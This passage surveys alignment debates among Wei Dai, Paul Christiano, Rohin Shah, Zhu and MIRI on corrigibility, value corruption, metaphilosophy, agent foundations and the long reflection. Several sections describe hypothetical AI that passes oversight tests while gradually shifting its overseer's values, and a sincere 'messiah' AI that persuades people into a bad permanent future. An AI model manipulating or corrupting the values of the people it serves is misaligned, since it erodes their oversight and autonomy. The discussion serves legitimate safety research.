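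Dai described an AI that could pass this test and still mislead its user. The AI openly tells the user that, according to its best understanding of moral philosophy, he should probably value X, and it offers to explain the arguments for and against. But it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument and presents them so clearly that they become very convincing. The user asks lots of questions, gets an honest answer to each, and ends up valuing X by mistake.

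Christiano said that the AI should be corrigible to the user as he is now, not as he was before the conversation, because otherwise there would be no basin of attraction. Dai answered that in this case the AI can move the basin. A toy calculation makes his point clearer. Let $u_t$ be the overseer's values in generation $t$ and $a_t$ the AI's estimate of them, both as points on a line. Suppose each new generation of AI closes half the gap:

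$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \tfrac{1}{2}(u_t - a_t).$$

The gap starts at 8 units. In one version the overseer's values stay fixed, and in the other her conversations with the AI move them away from the AI's first estimate by one unit per generation.

| Generation | Gap if her values stay fixed | Gap if her values drift | How far she has drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
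| 5 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 20 | Almost 0 | 2 | 20 |

After 20 generations of drift, the AI's estimate is still only 2 units behind her current values, so the result of a test comparing the two would be reassuring. But her values are now 20 units from where they started, and nothing corrects the drift.

A user's values might drift because she has learned something, so drift isn't always bad. Christiano wanted the AI to influence her values in the way she wants, so that she is no worse off than if she had reflected without it. Dai worried that small errors about what she wants could compound. Many users also have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, so the AI's own tendencies would largely determine the result.

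Christiano agreed that corrigibility doesn't solve these problems, but he considered them significantly less important. He thought it plausible that compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religion had already done more than AI will to change people's values in ways they didn't endorse. Dai expected AI to have a much larger effect than any other change in communication, because most conversations between people would eventually pass through it. Christiano also thought that people who have to make moral decisions in a hurry will sometimes get them wrong, with or without AI. Dai replied that he wanted an AI as competent at philosophy as at science, technology and persuasion, not one that never makes moral errors.

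Dai returned to the argument in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (April 2022). He argued that a corrigible AI is safe only if there is also a basin around the overseer's true values, so that a person who starts with distorted values ends up with the right ones. One commenter disagreed, arguing that each new AI in the chain refers back to the overseer and not to the previous AI. But the commenter assumed the overseer was stable, which Dai doubted. Another commenter guessed that a broad basin exists if people are careful enough.

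### The exchange between Dai and Shah

In February 2019, Shah posted a draft of his newsletter's opinion on Wei Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty. Shah was most optimistic that AI that defers to people would "just work", provided that enough overseers cared about getting philosophy right. Dai objected that nobody had sketched a plausible way to protect those overseers from value corruption without first solving hard philosophical problems.

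Shah thought that deliberate manipulation was mainly a problem of incentives, which policy work might solve. He expected overseers who cared about philosophy to think of the risk of accidental corruption themselves, as many researchers already had. If they told a corrigible AI about their concern, it would take care not to corrupt them.

Dai replied that competition would force AI companies to satisfy their users, so careful overseers wouldn't be enough. If one company refused to provide a dangerous technology, users could get it from a smaller developer that had copied or reinvented the AI. Shah accepted that AI sold to the public would obey its users, but he hoped most of the power would stay with the overseers. In his view, users could hurt themselves, but governments would stop them from seriously harming everyone else. He was also "quite afraid" of combining powerful AI with a democracy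 run by the AI's users, even if nobody had corrupted those users.

Dai objected again that so much power could corrupt the overseers or their companies. He thought the cautious choice would be to give nobody that much power, but he didn't know how to arrange this without causing other problems. Shah agreed that it was a problem but didn't propose a solution.

Dai also worried that the AI's own questions might be unsafe. In a fast-changing world, a corrigible AI has to keep asking what people want. For example, it might ask its overseer whether it may offer the public a drug that removes grief, and after a month of such questions she might no longer see why anyone should grieve. In an earlier discussion, he had compared a person to a badly designed AI, full of security holes, that had passed safety tests only on a very narrow range of inputs. He thought it was clearly unsafe for a much more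 powerful AI to ask people arbitrary questions. The AI would have to work out which smaller questions they could handle, and it might get this wrong.

Shah answered that these questions would presumably also corrupt her if she thought of them herself. The AI could help her develop a theory of value corruption and hold back dangerous questions until the theory was complete. This plan is sensible if there is time to wait, but the AI would have to recognise the dangerous questions before it had the theory that identifies them, and a competitor's AI might not wait.

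Dai's more general point was that people can want to be cautious without knowing how. For instance, a careful overseer might block every new technology and leave her country defenceless against a less careful one. Shah replied that anyone who wanted to solve this today would try to learn how to be cautious, and that AI could help them. Dai cited Zhu's point that some dangers have to be dealt with before an AI has time to learn philosophy, and Shah asked why the same wasn't true of dangers today. Even if people already have this problem, as Shah's question suggests, AI could still make it worse. Dai thought that without AI, moral progress would have a better chance of keeping up with technology, though he would still be quite concerned.

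Shah then asked whether these arguments counted equally against Dai's preferred approaches. Dai thought they did not, because an AI that understood philosophical reasoning, or that aimed at the conclusions of idealised humans, could undo the damage once it was powerful enough, for example by persuading a corrupted user to change back. Shah replied that the overseer and a corrigible AI could build such a system together, and that the AI's help should only make this easier.

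Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself part of philosophy, so AI probably won't help much with it unless people have already made progress. Shah replied that this could mean two things. If it means metaphilosophy is too hard for AI to help with, that is true whether or not anyone starts work now, so it gives no reason to start. If it means AI can't help because people neglected the subject, he saw no reason to believe it, since people could tell the AI that they care about metaphilosophy and had put it off because other problems were more urgent.

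Shah is right that the circularity doesn't make the problem hopeless. People learned to reason better long before they had any theory of reasoning, and an AI that was only fairly good at philosophy might help them improve it in small steps. But Dai asked how people without such a theory could tell whether the AI was helping or misleading them, and Shah didn't answer this directly. The difficulty is that people would have to assess each step using the same judgement they were trying to improve.

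The rest of the exchange was about whether AI would speed up technology more than philosophy. Shah had noted that technology already advances faster, so Dai needed to show that AI would make the imbalance worse. Suppose AI makes technological progress ten times as fast and philosophical progress five times as fast. In a decade, people would get a century of inventions but only 50 years of philosophy to help them decide how to use those inventions. If AI sped up both tenfold, philosophy would advance as fast relative to technology as it does now.

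Shah thought the difference might even shrink. He argued that humans are only just capable of philosophy and other animals can't do it at all, so there may be more room for improvement in philosophy than in technology. Dai expected companies to spend more on technical ability because customers want it. He added that experiments help keep technical work on track, and philosophy has nothing similar. Shah replied that society already spends more on technology.

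Shah removed the optimistic claim from his newsletter because he had no good arguments for it, but he remained optimistic. One reason he gave for his optimism was that over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seemed to have improved the world faster than technology had pushed people into situations they couldn't handle. But he acknowledged that if our ancestors' values had been corrupted along the way, we wouldn't see it as corruption.

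### Zhu's sincere and persuasive AI

In 2018, Zhu described how a corrigible AI could lead people to a terrible outcome without deceiving them. He compared it to a messiah who sincerely wants to help his followers. The messiah listens to their criticism, tells them his plans, and never has to force anyone, because they want to do what he suggests. If he came to believe that they should all drink cyanide, they might happily do it.

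Zhu, who didn't expect an AI to kill its followers, wrote a story in which one saves the world from destroying itself and ends hunger and disease. Within a few years, 90 per cent of people have moved their minds into a virtual world. They approve of every step as they ask the AI for better and better experiences, and eventually they all decide to spend eternity in blissful tranquillity. Then the last moral philosopher on Earth asks the AI to help suffering wild animals. It tells him that the computers are busy keeping everyone blissful. The people in the virtual world would have wanted to help the animals if they had thought about it first, but they never did, and now they don't want to be disturbed.

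One commenter asked why people with far more time and intelligence than anyone has today would make worse decisions. He also thought new technology could lead to the same result without AI. Zhu agreed, but thought AI made it more likely. He argued that good ideas usually spread from reasonable people to a few powerful ones, and from them to everyone else. If AI makes one group much more powerful than the rest and that group ignores reasonable people, the world might never become reasonable.

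The same commenter argued that an AI that tries to change people's behaviour isn't corrigible, whatever it believes about its own motives. Zhu's AI was supposed to pick actions that people approve of when they see them, not to make people more approving later. Zhu answered that this leaves the AI too many options, because people would now approve of many different actions that lead to very different futures. He compared the situation to looking after an infant in the wilderness with instructions to keep the infant alive but not to try to affect it in any other way.

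Another participant gave a more ordinary example, in which nobody means any harm. A user asks an AI to help him survive, and it converts him to a religion because church members support each other. The overseer who trained the AI thinks of this as religious education, so she never taught it to avoid such conversions.

Zhu accepted some of the criticism. He withdrew his claim that the AI would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men, and agreed that developers could lower the risk of manipulation by limiting the AI's abilities or restricting it to narrow tasks. But he found it hard to imagine an AI with superhuman skill at engineering or global strategy that wasn't also superhumanly persuasive. He and another commenter agreed that a corrigible AI would probably not kill everyone, but that its operators could still get stuck in a bad future because of their own poor philosophy.

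### The long reflection

Leaving philosophy for later only works if someone eventually does it. In the long reflection, people would set aside time for philosophy before anyone settles space, and would avoid irreversible choices until they were ready to decide what to do with the universe. Dai thought he had got the idea from an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, but he wasn't sure who had suggested it first.

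Which choices are irreversible also depends on people's values. Dai gave the example of a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering and might think people should devote all their resources to preventing the settlement of space, because settlers would take suffering with them. By her standards, every year spent on anything else is an irreversible loss. Shah replied that he meant something closer to continuing the status quo. This is easier to follow, but it favours people who find the status quo acceptable.

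The long reflection requires everyone who could settle space to agree not to, and to keep that agreement for longer than most governments last. Shah was weakly optimistic about this. He didn't know whether people would have to stop developing technology or only stay out of space, and he was happy to leave that to them and their AI. He thought people accept limits on their future more easily than limits on what they are already doing, especially if they are about to get something good, so someone who will soon own a hovercar may not mind waiting for a trip to Mars.

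Dai asked whether this reasoning would also have shown, when AI was new, that people would agree not to build it. If so, alignment research was never urgent. People made no such agreement, which is some evidence against Shah's hope, although AI made money at every stage of its development and settling distant galaxies won't make money for a very long time.

Deferential AI may also make agreements harder to enforce. A commenter on *Corrigibility* pointed out that if people can always overrule their AI, it can't make promises that bind them. A "treaty AI" that enforced an agreement between two countries couldn't be corrigible to either of them. The reply was that the AI could answer to some kind of court, though this would leave the problem of how to set up the court.

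### Why few researchers worked on the problem

Christiano told Dai in 2018 that he supported work on human safety problems but had little doubt about what he should do himself. Dai asked him to explain, because otherwise it might seem that nearly everyone with the right skills should work on something else. Christiano answered that he was one of the main people developing what he considered the most plausible approach to intent alignment, and had built up a lot of intuition about it that he couldn't easily pass on. He also thought other dangers were more serious, such as AI giving people access to destructive technologies before they became any better at cooperating.

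Shah found it harder to publish papers on the subject. People at his research centre in Berkeley had discussed whether humans have adversarial examples, but usually in vision rather than in their values. He also thought researchers who hoped to improve safety gradually, alongside AI's abilities, could leave this problem to the future. This makes sense if people can notice the problem before it becomes serious. They might not notice value corruption, because people who have lost their old values may not think anything is wrong.

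Dai reported that nobody had explicitly disagreed with him, but that some researchers went silent when he pointed out that their proposals seemed to assume that humans are safe. He thought existing alignment researchers would probably have to be the first to take up the problem, and suggested that AI researchers might have a moral responsibility for problems they help to create.

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai described what four unnamed people had told him by 2023, mostly in private. Person A was fairly confident that the first AGI would gain a big lead and, if aligned, quickly let people upload their minds to computers and then leave philosophical questions to the uploads. Person B had an unpublished idea for making AI good at philosophy but was too busy to discuss it. Person C kept metaphilosophy in mind while working mostly on other things. Person D thought metaphilosophy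 was important and neglected but was better suited to working on intent alignment. Christiano had publicly given the same reason.

None of these positions refutes Dai's argument, though Person B's idea might if it worked. Dai concluded that the problem was far from under control. Four people are a small sample, and we have only his summaries of their views. But he had also listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find and heard nobody mention the subject. Years later, the Alignment Forum's topic page *Human-AI Safety* was still a stub, and Dai had written the first four posts on its list.

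One commenter on Dai's 2023 post was very interested in metaphilosophy but wouldn't work on it full time. He expected AI to kill everyone soon unless governments regulated it, so he considered metaphilosophy important but less urgent. It also had no good institutions or funding, and he thought raising it with a politician worried about job losses would damage his credibility.

### Problems that leaders can't see

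In 2025, Dai gave a reason why leaving philosophy for later might be dangerous. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They probably won't release an AI, or allow its release, while a legible problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may release the AI without a solution.

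Dai argued that work on highly legible problems may therefore do little good or even cause harm, because it lets companies release AGI sooner. Suppose a company won't release its AI until it reliably follows instructions, and nobody there has thought about value corruption. If training the AI to follow instructions takes ten years, other researchers have ten years to explain value corruption to the company, but if someone finds a way to do the training next year, those researchers have only one. On this view, solving intent alignment first could leave less time for the philosophy that people had planned to do later.

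A reader doubted that leaders would delay releasing an AI even for legible problems. He expected competition to push them into releasing one with a clearly demonstrated 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Dai replied that his own argument would then apply to whichever problems do delay a release. But if no problem would delay a release, the argument gives no reason to avoid work on intent alignment, because releasing an AI that doesn't follow instructions would be worse than releasing one that does.

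*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists the problems Dai had tried to make people see. One is that AI needs to be good at philosophy if people are going to rely on it for safety research. Dai felt some hopelessness about explaining all the problems to the relevant people, and wondered whether future AI advisors might understand them instead. But many of the problems are philosophical, so this would work only if the advisors were already good at philosophy. A commenter proposed that people ask a corrigible AI to write a guide to building a truly friendly AI, then follow it. This proposal has the same difficulty, because people would have to judge whether the guide was right.

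People who plan to defer to AI eventually also need to decide when it is ready. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Fin Moorhouse interviewed Dai about whether people must solve metaphilosophy before trusting AI with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether AI's wisdom will inevitably lag dangerously behind its skill at coding, mathematics and science. If it does, companies could have good reasons to let AI run their laboratories years before anyone should take its advice on philosophy. Success in the laboratory would then be poor evidence that people can trust an AI's answers about what to do with the universe.

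## Whether agent foundations offered a route to AI that does philosophy correctly

People could more easily decide whether to trust an AI's advice on philosophy if they had an exact account of good reasoning to compare it with. Agent foundations researchers tried to supply parts of one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey from MIRI, lists the obstacles. For example, an embedded agent's model of the world has to fit inside that world, and the agent's parts may work against each other. These obstacles raise philosophical questions about knowledge, choice and the self, which MIRI wanted to turn into mathematics.

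### A bet on which decision theories disagree

In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. The question is whether you should pay once the coin has landed tails.

If you start from what you now know, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. But if you had chosen a policy before the toss, the policy of paying would have had an expected value of

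$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10{,}000) - \tfrac{1}{2}(100) = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and the policy of refusing would have had a value of zero.

The two best-known theories recommend refusing. An agent that follows causal decision theory picks the action that will cause the best results, and one that follows evidential decision theory picks the action that would be the best news. Both agents take the tails as given. An agent that follows Dai's updateless decision theory pays, because it acts on the policy it would have chosen before it saw the coin. The vague question of whether to keep a bargain that you would have accepted in advance becomes a choice between two formulas. With $o$ for what the agent has observed, it can choose the best action $a$ or the best policy $\pi$:

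$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, o] \quad\text{or}\quad \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi].$$

This is real progress, because anyone can now work out what each rule recommends in a new case. But the mathematics doesn't show which rule is rational. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion between MIRI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Abram Demski says updateless decision theory gets this problem right and an earlier theory gets it wrong. Someone who thinks it is foolish to hand over $100 for nothing would say the opposite. Academic philosophers haven't adopted MIRI's view. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a decision theorist who refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares on a related theory explains why that theory struggled to gain traction in academic philosophy, and why the referee thought it was wrong.

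### Betting on mathematical claims

Logical induction is MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It treats the reasoner as a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim turns out true and nothing if false, and the reasoner's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

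Suppose the reasoner prices each claim that some distant digit of π is a 7 at 30 cents, although only about one in ten of these digits is a 7. A trader who sells a share in every claim collects 30 cents each time and pays out 10 cents on average. The trader makes about $200 after 1,000 claims and keeps profiting indefinitely. To satisfy the criterion, the reasoner must eventually lower its price to about 10 cents or find a quick way to predict the digits.

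The guarantee applies only in the long run, so an observer can't tell whether today's price is final, as with Dai's machine that can always change its answer. The theory also corrects mistakes only where shares eventually pay out. Nobody can settle a share in the claim that a simulated creature can suffer, and before anyone could trade it, someone would have to define suffering in a formal language. The criterion also doesn't require the reasoner to think about the creature before it thinks about π. A reasoner with the goal of protecting the creature and one with the goal of torturing it could both satisfy the criterion.

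MIRI's two theories also fit together badly. An updateless agent judges its policies by its earliest beliefs, which should already include everything it might learn. A logical inductor starts out very ignorant and adds structure to its beliefs over time, so its earliest beliefs are a poor basis for judging policies.

### Zhu's account and Dai's reply

In April 2018 Zhu published *My take on agent foundations*, an interpretation of the programme that he hadn't discussed with MIRI. He saw the research as a way to define metaphilosophical competence exactly. With good definitions, researchers could ask whether a given AI would avoid epistemic pits and catastrophes, and perhaps prove that it would, even if the AI was an opaque neural network. They might also prove that each new model in an amplification scheme stays aligned. He thought people were wrong to imagine that MIRI wanted to build an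 AGI by combining a decision theory module with a logical induction module, an approach he expected to fail.

Logical induction was Zhu's main example. The known algorithm for it is far too slow to use, but Zhu thought its purpose was to show that the criterion can be satisfied. He also argued that the criterion is exactly the condition for never staying in an epistemic pit forever, because a permanent pit is a pattern of mistakes that some trader could exploit without end. The reasoner that overprices sevens is in a pit of this kind. However, the pits in his thought experiment about amplified people were more like a world that stays religious forever, and no trader can profit from a mistake about religion. A reasoner could also spend a million years in a pit and still satisfy the criterion, so satisfying it would not make a reasoner safe to put in control of the world.

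Another commenter agreed that conceptual clarity was a key motive for the research but said that formal proofs about AI systems were not. The commenter compared AI researchers to people trying to build a rocket before anyone had developed calculus or orbital mechanics. With enough explosives they might get something off the planet, the commenter said, but they would need to understand what they were building to succeed at the first attempt.

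Dai thought Zhu was misusing the word "metaphilosophical". MIRI was doing philosophy when it worked on decision theory and logical uncertainty, but it wasn't studying how people do philosophy or how a machine could. He wrote that MIRI couldn't create an AI that was competent at philosophy even if it solved every open problem on its agenda. Zhu seemed to him to mean a mixture of rationality and philosophical competence, part of which MIRI was formalising.

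Zhu accepted that his wording was confusing, but he suspected that a sufficiently rational agent would also be competent at philosophy. He thought philosophy was like science with very sparse and noisy data, where intuitions are the data and definitions are hypotheses meant to fit them. The logical induction paper, for instance, starts with a list of properties that good mathematical guesses should have, and its criterion satisfies most of them. Zhu found it hard to imagine a sufficiently rational AGI getting confused about theology.

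Dai found this plausible but wasn't convinced. He pointed out that a robot could work out what rationality is without acting on it, if its philosophy module were connected only to a speaker. He also asked where the intuitions come from, since people have different ones and having good ones is important to being good at philosophy. For example, if some people feel that they should pay in counterfactual mugging and others feel that they shouldn't, someone has to decide which feelings are noise before any theory can fit the data. Zhu counted that decision as part of the skill of not being confused by words, but MIRI had no theory of it.

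### What Dai thought decision theory was for

Dai still thought decision theory was worth studying, and in July 2019 he gave his reasons in *On the purposes of decision theory research*. It could help people understand the nature of rationality and reveal how an AI might fail if it made decisions in a flawed way. It might also help with puzzles like free will and give people firmer foundations for their own reasoning. On this view, decision theory is useful to metaphilosophy mostly as a case study that could show whether philosophers make real progress and what kind of thinking produces it.

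It seemed to him an unusually good one. A decision theory has to solve many problems at once, so it is easier to notice when one theory improves on another. By comparison, he expected endless argument over how to tell whether a physical system is having a good or a bad experience. But he acknowledged that decision theory had shown little clear progress in recent years, which could count against his view.

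Dai wasn't optimistic that people could solve decision theory definitively enough to build the answer into a superintelligent AI and leave it there. Any theory they came up with might have a flaw that other agents could exploit, or that made it bad at cooperating. Suppose two agents can predict each other well, and each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that agent loses 1 point and the other gains 3. Each suspects that the other will cooperate 1 per cent of the time with a partner who does the same, and never with anyone else. Both therefore cooperate 1 per cent of the time, and each expects

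$$(0.01)^2(2) + (0.01)(0.99)(3) + (0.99)(0.01)(-1) = 0.02$$

points instead of the 2 they could have had. Neither can do better by defecting every time, because that brings 0. Researchers at the time had no general solution that avoided such traps without making the agents easy to exploit. Dai preferred that a superintelligent AI spend its computing power on finding flaws like this before it committed itself to any particular theory.

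### Settling the questions in advance

MIRI's programme might have led in several ways to AI that gets philosophy right. In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013), Dai called the plan of settling every philosophical question beforehand "normative AI". This plan would involve solving decision theory and logical uncertainty along with many other problems, including ethics and consciousness.

The main danger here is the researchers' own errors. Carl Shulman had suggested that a small, careful team could adopt very high standards of proof and abandon any design it couldn't show to be safe. Dai replied in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013) that philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction but fully solved almost no significant problems. A team with standards as high as Shulman wanted could foresee that it would never meet them, so Dai asked why it should aim for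 that outcome. If the team relaxed its standards, a mistake could become permanent. One of Dai's readers was more hopeful, because AI might take a very long time to develop or many more people might join the work.

A commenter on another post suggested a way to manage with incomplete theories. If developers knew only causal and evidential decision theory, they could build an AI that asks people for help whenever the two disagree. The AI would ask about Newcomb's problem, where an evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes two, but not about counterfactual mugging, where both refuse to pay.

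MIRI didn't plan to settle everything in advance. In *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser* (2017), it wrote that people could say very little with confidence about which long-run outcomes are desirable. It warned that anyone who rushed to lock in one idea of the best future would probably make catastrophic mistakes, both in choosing the goal and in carrying it out.

### Writing down how philosophy works

Dai's other two approaches give the AI a way of doing philosophy instead of a list of answers. He called an approach black-box if the AI relies on human philosophers for this ability, and white-box if people understand the ability well enough to program it. He hoped that a white-box AI could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, which would also help against value corruption.

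In the July 2019 discussion, a reader asked how making an AI that can correct its own decision theory could be easier than solving decision theory, since such an AI has in a sense solved it. Dai compared the problem to factoring a large number, where finding a method is much easier than trying to factor the number directly. The reader also asked how anyone could trust an AI to remove its flaws if people couldn't check for those flaws themselves. Dai answered that nobody has a formal definition of a flaw in decision theory, and that such a definition might itself be flawed, so researchers could never rule out having missed a flaw, however long they searched.

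That argument seems to count equally against metaphilosophy, which also has no definition of a flaw. Dai guessed that mistakes in metaphilosophy would matter less because the correct version may have a larger basin of attraction, so an AI that started out roughly right would improve. He argued that people don't seem to use a decision theory that would by itself lead them to the correct one, but that their way of doing philosophy plausibly does correct itself. The evidence for this self-correction is thin. Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since 1969, and Dai thinks many of them are still wrong about it. If he is right, human philosophy corrects itself very slowly, and an AI that copied it might act long before it reached the right answer.

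Another commenter feared what a superintelligent AI's philosophy would look like. He imagined a theory that took 25 billion years to explain but implied, in short, that the AI had to kill him. He also thought the problem was circular, because people need a safe AI to answer the question but need the answer to build a safe AI. Dai saw no feasible alternative to leaving some of the complexity to AI. He wished people would agree not to build AGI until they had researched its safety exhaustively, but he didn't think they would.

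None of MIRI's published plans from this period includes a white-box design. A later essay from AI Impacts comes closer to one by defining philosophical reasoning in terms of agents. It treats philosophy as dividing up reality as a whole, while each specialised field divides up its own part. It defines wisdom as a set of rules for judging other rules of thumb by predicting what would happen to an agent who used them. A program could perhaps judge a rule about investing money this way, but to judge a rule about what makes a life worth living, it would need to know which consequences count as good.

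### A limited AI that buys time

MIRI once had a more direct plan. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that civilisation wasn't handling the problem of friendly AI, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a reply from MIRI's side also defined success as building such an AI. At that time, MIRI aimed to build an AI that would reshape the world according to humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

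By December 2017 MIRI thought the most likely good outcome would begin with a much more modest system. Developers would first choose approaches to AGI that people can understand. A careful project with a lead over its competitors would then build a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the abilities needed to automate a small set of science and engineering tasks. The project would use the resulting technology to end what MIRI called the acute risk period, in which somebody could destroy the world with AGI. In the stable period that followed, much like the long reflection, people could improve their judgement and perhaps solve the full alignment problem before deciding what the long-run future should be.

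A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explained that this was MIRI's picture of how things might go well and that MIRI wasn't trying to build AGI itself. "Minimal" referred to the system's abilities, since each additional ability would also have to be aligned, and developers should still work as hard as possible on its safety. In the comments, a reader called Issa wrote that MIRI had moved from one step to two and apparently to three. He said that MIRI hadn't explained why it changed its mind, and that Dai had made the same point.

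Of the three routes, this one requires the least work from philosophers before the first AI exists. The AI also doesn't need to discuss ethics with anyone, so it has fewer opportunities to corrupt people's values. But people still decide how to use it. MIRI wanted the project to have trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good, which included enough moral humility not to carry out every idea that sounded good. MIRI didn't believe any existing project met all its conditions. The commanders would also have the power to stop everyone else's research, and Dai worried that such power corrupts.

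The people who use the time could fail too, by spending a thousand years defending the views they started with or by agreeing on a mistake. The fundraiser post expresses only a hope that decision-makers will develop better insight and reasoning. Uploads, whose minds run on computers, would have the same difficulty. If they thought a thousand times as fast as other people, they could fit a century of philosophy into about five weeks, but they would do it with the judgement they already had.

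### What theory could take out of human hands

Precise theory can make AI less dependent on fallible people. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 2 per cent chance of having the disease, although many people guess far higher. An AI that learned probability by imitating people would copy their mistake, while one that used Bayes' rule would avoid it. If MIRI had produced similar rules for other kinds of reasoning, developers would have needed AI to imitate people less.

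Christiano accepted a version of this argument when he said that success at MIRI might remove the need to learn corrigible reasoning from a human trainer, though the user would still be needed. Researchers would also still be needed, to decide which definition of corrigible reasoning is right. But a whole profession could spend years inspecting that definition, which is impossible for each of the millions of judgements that go into training.

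*Indirect decision theory* argues the opposite, that people can delegate understanding decision theory to AI. An AI whose goal already refers to what a person would conclude after ideal reflection could use the same reflection to settle how it should make decisions. This would save MIRI's researchers a lot of work, but it makes the AI depend even more on the person who reflects. If she would never give up a bad decision theory, however long she thought, the AI would adopt it too.

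One machine learning researcher doubted that theory from agent foundations would arrive in time to help. He argued that updateless decision theory and logical induction had little to do with understanding AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, and he expected them to be no more relevant to the first powerful AI systems. He thought people could align those systems more directly, then use them to work out agent foundations before building anything much more capable. Another commenter replied that older theories of probability, games and choice had helped people build systems like AlphaGo's successor. The researcher agreed that a successful theory of embedded agency could matter in the same way, but he would be surprised if that happened should powerful AI come soon.

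### The programme after 2019

MIRI didn't produce the theory it had hoped for. In 2017 it had started a largely confidential programme alongside agent foundations, which involved much more engineering and aimed to find kinds of AI that are easier to align. In 2020 it announced that this programme had largely failed. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release made politicians and the public more worried about AI, MIRI made policy its priority. It now thought governments might pass laws to delay AI smarter than humans, and that humanity might take on a large new project to end the acute risk period. Policy was still its priority in 2025.

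Other researchers continued with the theory, and in 2025 one of them suggested studying agents that invent a theory of agents to improve their own thinking, and agents that learn to express some of their intuitive knowledge, such as what they value, in a formal language. The second idea is close to Zhu's picture of philosophy as fitting definitions to intuitions, except that the machine would do the fitting. Others still doubted the whole subject. One critic complained in a discussion of agent foundations that year that virtually every attempt to explain it on LessWrong had left him unsatisfied, and he suspected that the problem was the topic rather than the people explaining it.

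## Whether machine learning offered a route to AI that does philosophy correctly

MIRI wanted people to understand good reasoning before they built machines that reason, but students learn philosophy without first having a theory of how to do it. They read arguments, watch their teachers attack some and defend others, try a few of their own, and slowly improve. Researchers in prosaic alignment could hope that a machine would learn the same way. If developers trained a model on enough human writing, and then on enough human judgements of its answers, it might acquire the whole skill, including the parts that no philosopher can describe.

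That alone wouldn't solve Dai's problem. The model's skill at philosophy would have to keep pace with its skill at engineering. The model would also have to use its philosophical skill when people consulted it, instead of telling them what they wanted to hear, and people would need a way to check which it was doing.

### What Shah and Dai expected in 2019

Shah gave his reasons for optimism in February 2019, in the comments on Wei Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty. He thought developers were producing AI much as evolution and upbringing produce people. His examples were OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which had learned to play complicated video games, and the language model GPT-2. If powerful AI came soon, he expected it to come from similar methods and to have roughly human strengths and weaknesses. He therefore expected it to speed up philosophy about as much as it sped up technology.

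He also suggested that philosophy might get ahead of science, because most scientific work needs slow real-world experiments that yield little data, whereas a lot of philosophy is already on the internet for a model to read. Shah called this prediction very sketchy.

Dai replied that scientists and engineers also publish papers, and guessed that they had written at least ten times as much as philosophers. More importantly, they can check their ideas. If a model proposes a thousand new catalysts, a laboratory can test them and discard the ones that don't work, so developers can train the model intensively and still know whether it is right. They have no comparable test for a model that proposes theories of personal identity.

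Dai also objected, in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, that nobody can observe the changing state of a philosopher's mind. A published paper usually leaves out the arguments its author dropped and the experience that made her distrust them. He granted that AI might pick up philosophical ability anyway, as people somehow did, but if it didn't, nobody would find out until human-level AI already existed.

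Shah agreed that experiments give science an advantage if machine learning works on the problems directly. He thought philosophy would probably need an indirect method, such as amplification, because there wasn't enough data for the direct approach. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier point about plentiful text, and it left similarity to human development as his main reason for optimism.

### Whether the methods of science carry over

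In June 2023, Carl Shulman gave Dai a different reason for optimism. Science and prediction markets correct themselves, though imperfectly, and Shulman thought aligned AI could do much more of whatever makes this correction possible. For example, thousands of copies could cross-examine each other about the suffering of fish, look for contradictions in each other's answers, and forecast the answers to related factual questions, all for far less than it would cost to pay people to do it. Shulman expected this to produce strong agreement in philosophy and the social sciences as well as in science.

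Dai hadn't seen the idea in enough detail to judge it, and most new ideas in philosophy and AI safety fail. He also thought people understood how science works much better than how philosophy works. Since scientists and philosophers don't seem to make progress in the same way, he found it suspicious that the same AI methods would happen to suit both.

Another commenter asked whether it was a coincidence that Dai was good at both philosophy and cryptography, and suggested that both require intelligence and careful thinking. Dai answered that cryptographers have to be intelligent and careful to last in their field, but that many who were much better than he was at technical work weren't particularly good philosophers. He guessed that philosophy also takes good intuitions, beginning with the intuition that it is worth doing, but he couldn't break this down any further.

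*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) presents the case against Dai's suspicion. Williamson regards philosophy as a non-natural science, like mathematics, that differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. He thinks theoretical physics may be closer to analytic philosophy than to experimental physics. He also thinks philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, both great and mediocre, rather than through a few visionaries. If he is right, an AI that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy, and many copies could work on small parts of a problem at once. The post reports a shift over the previous six months from leaning towards Williamson's view to thinking Dai was more likely to be right, though without much confidence.

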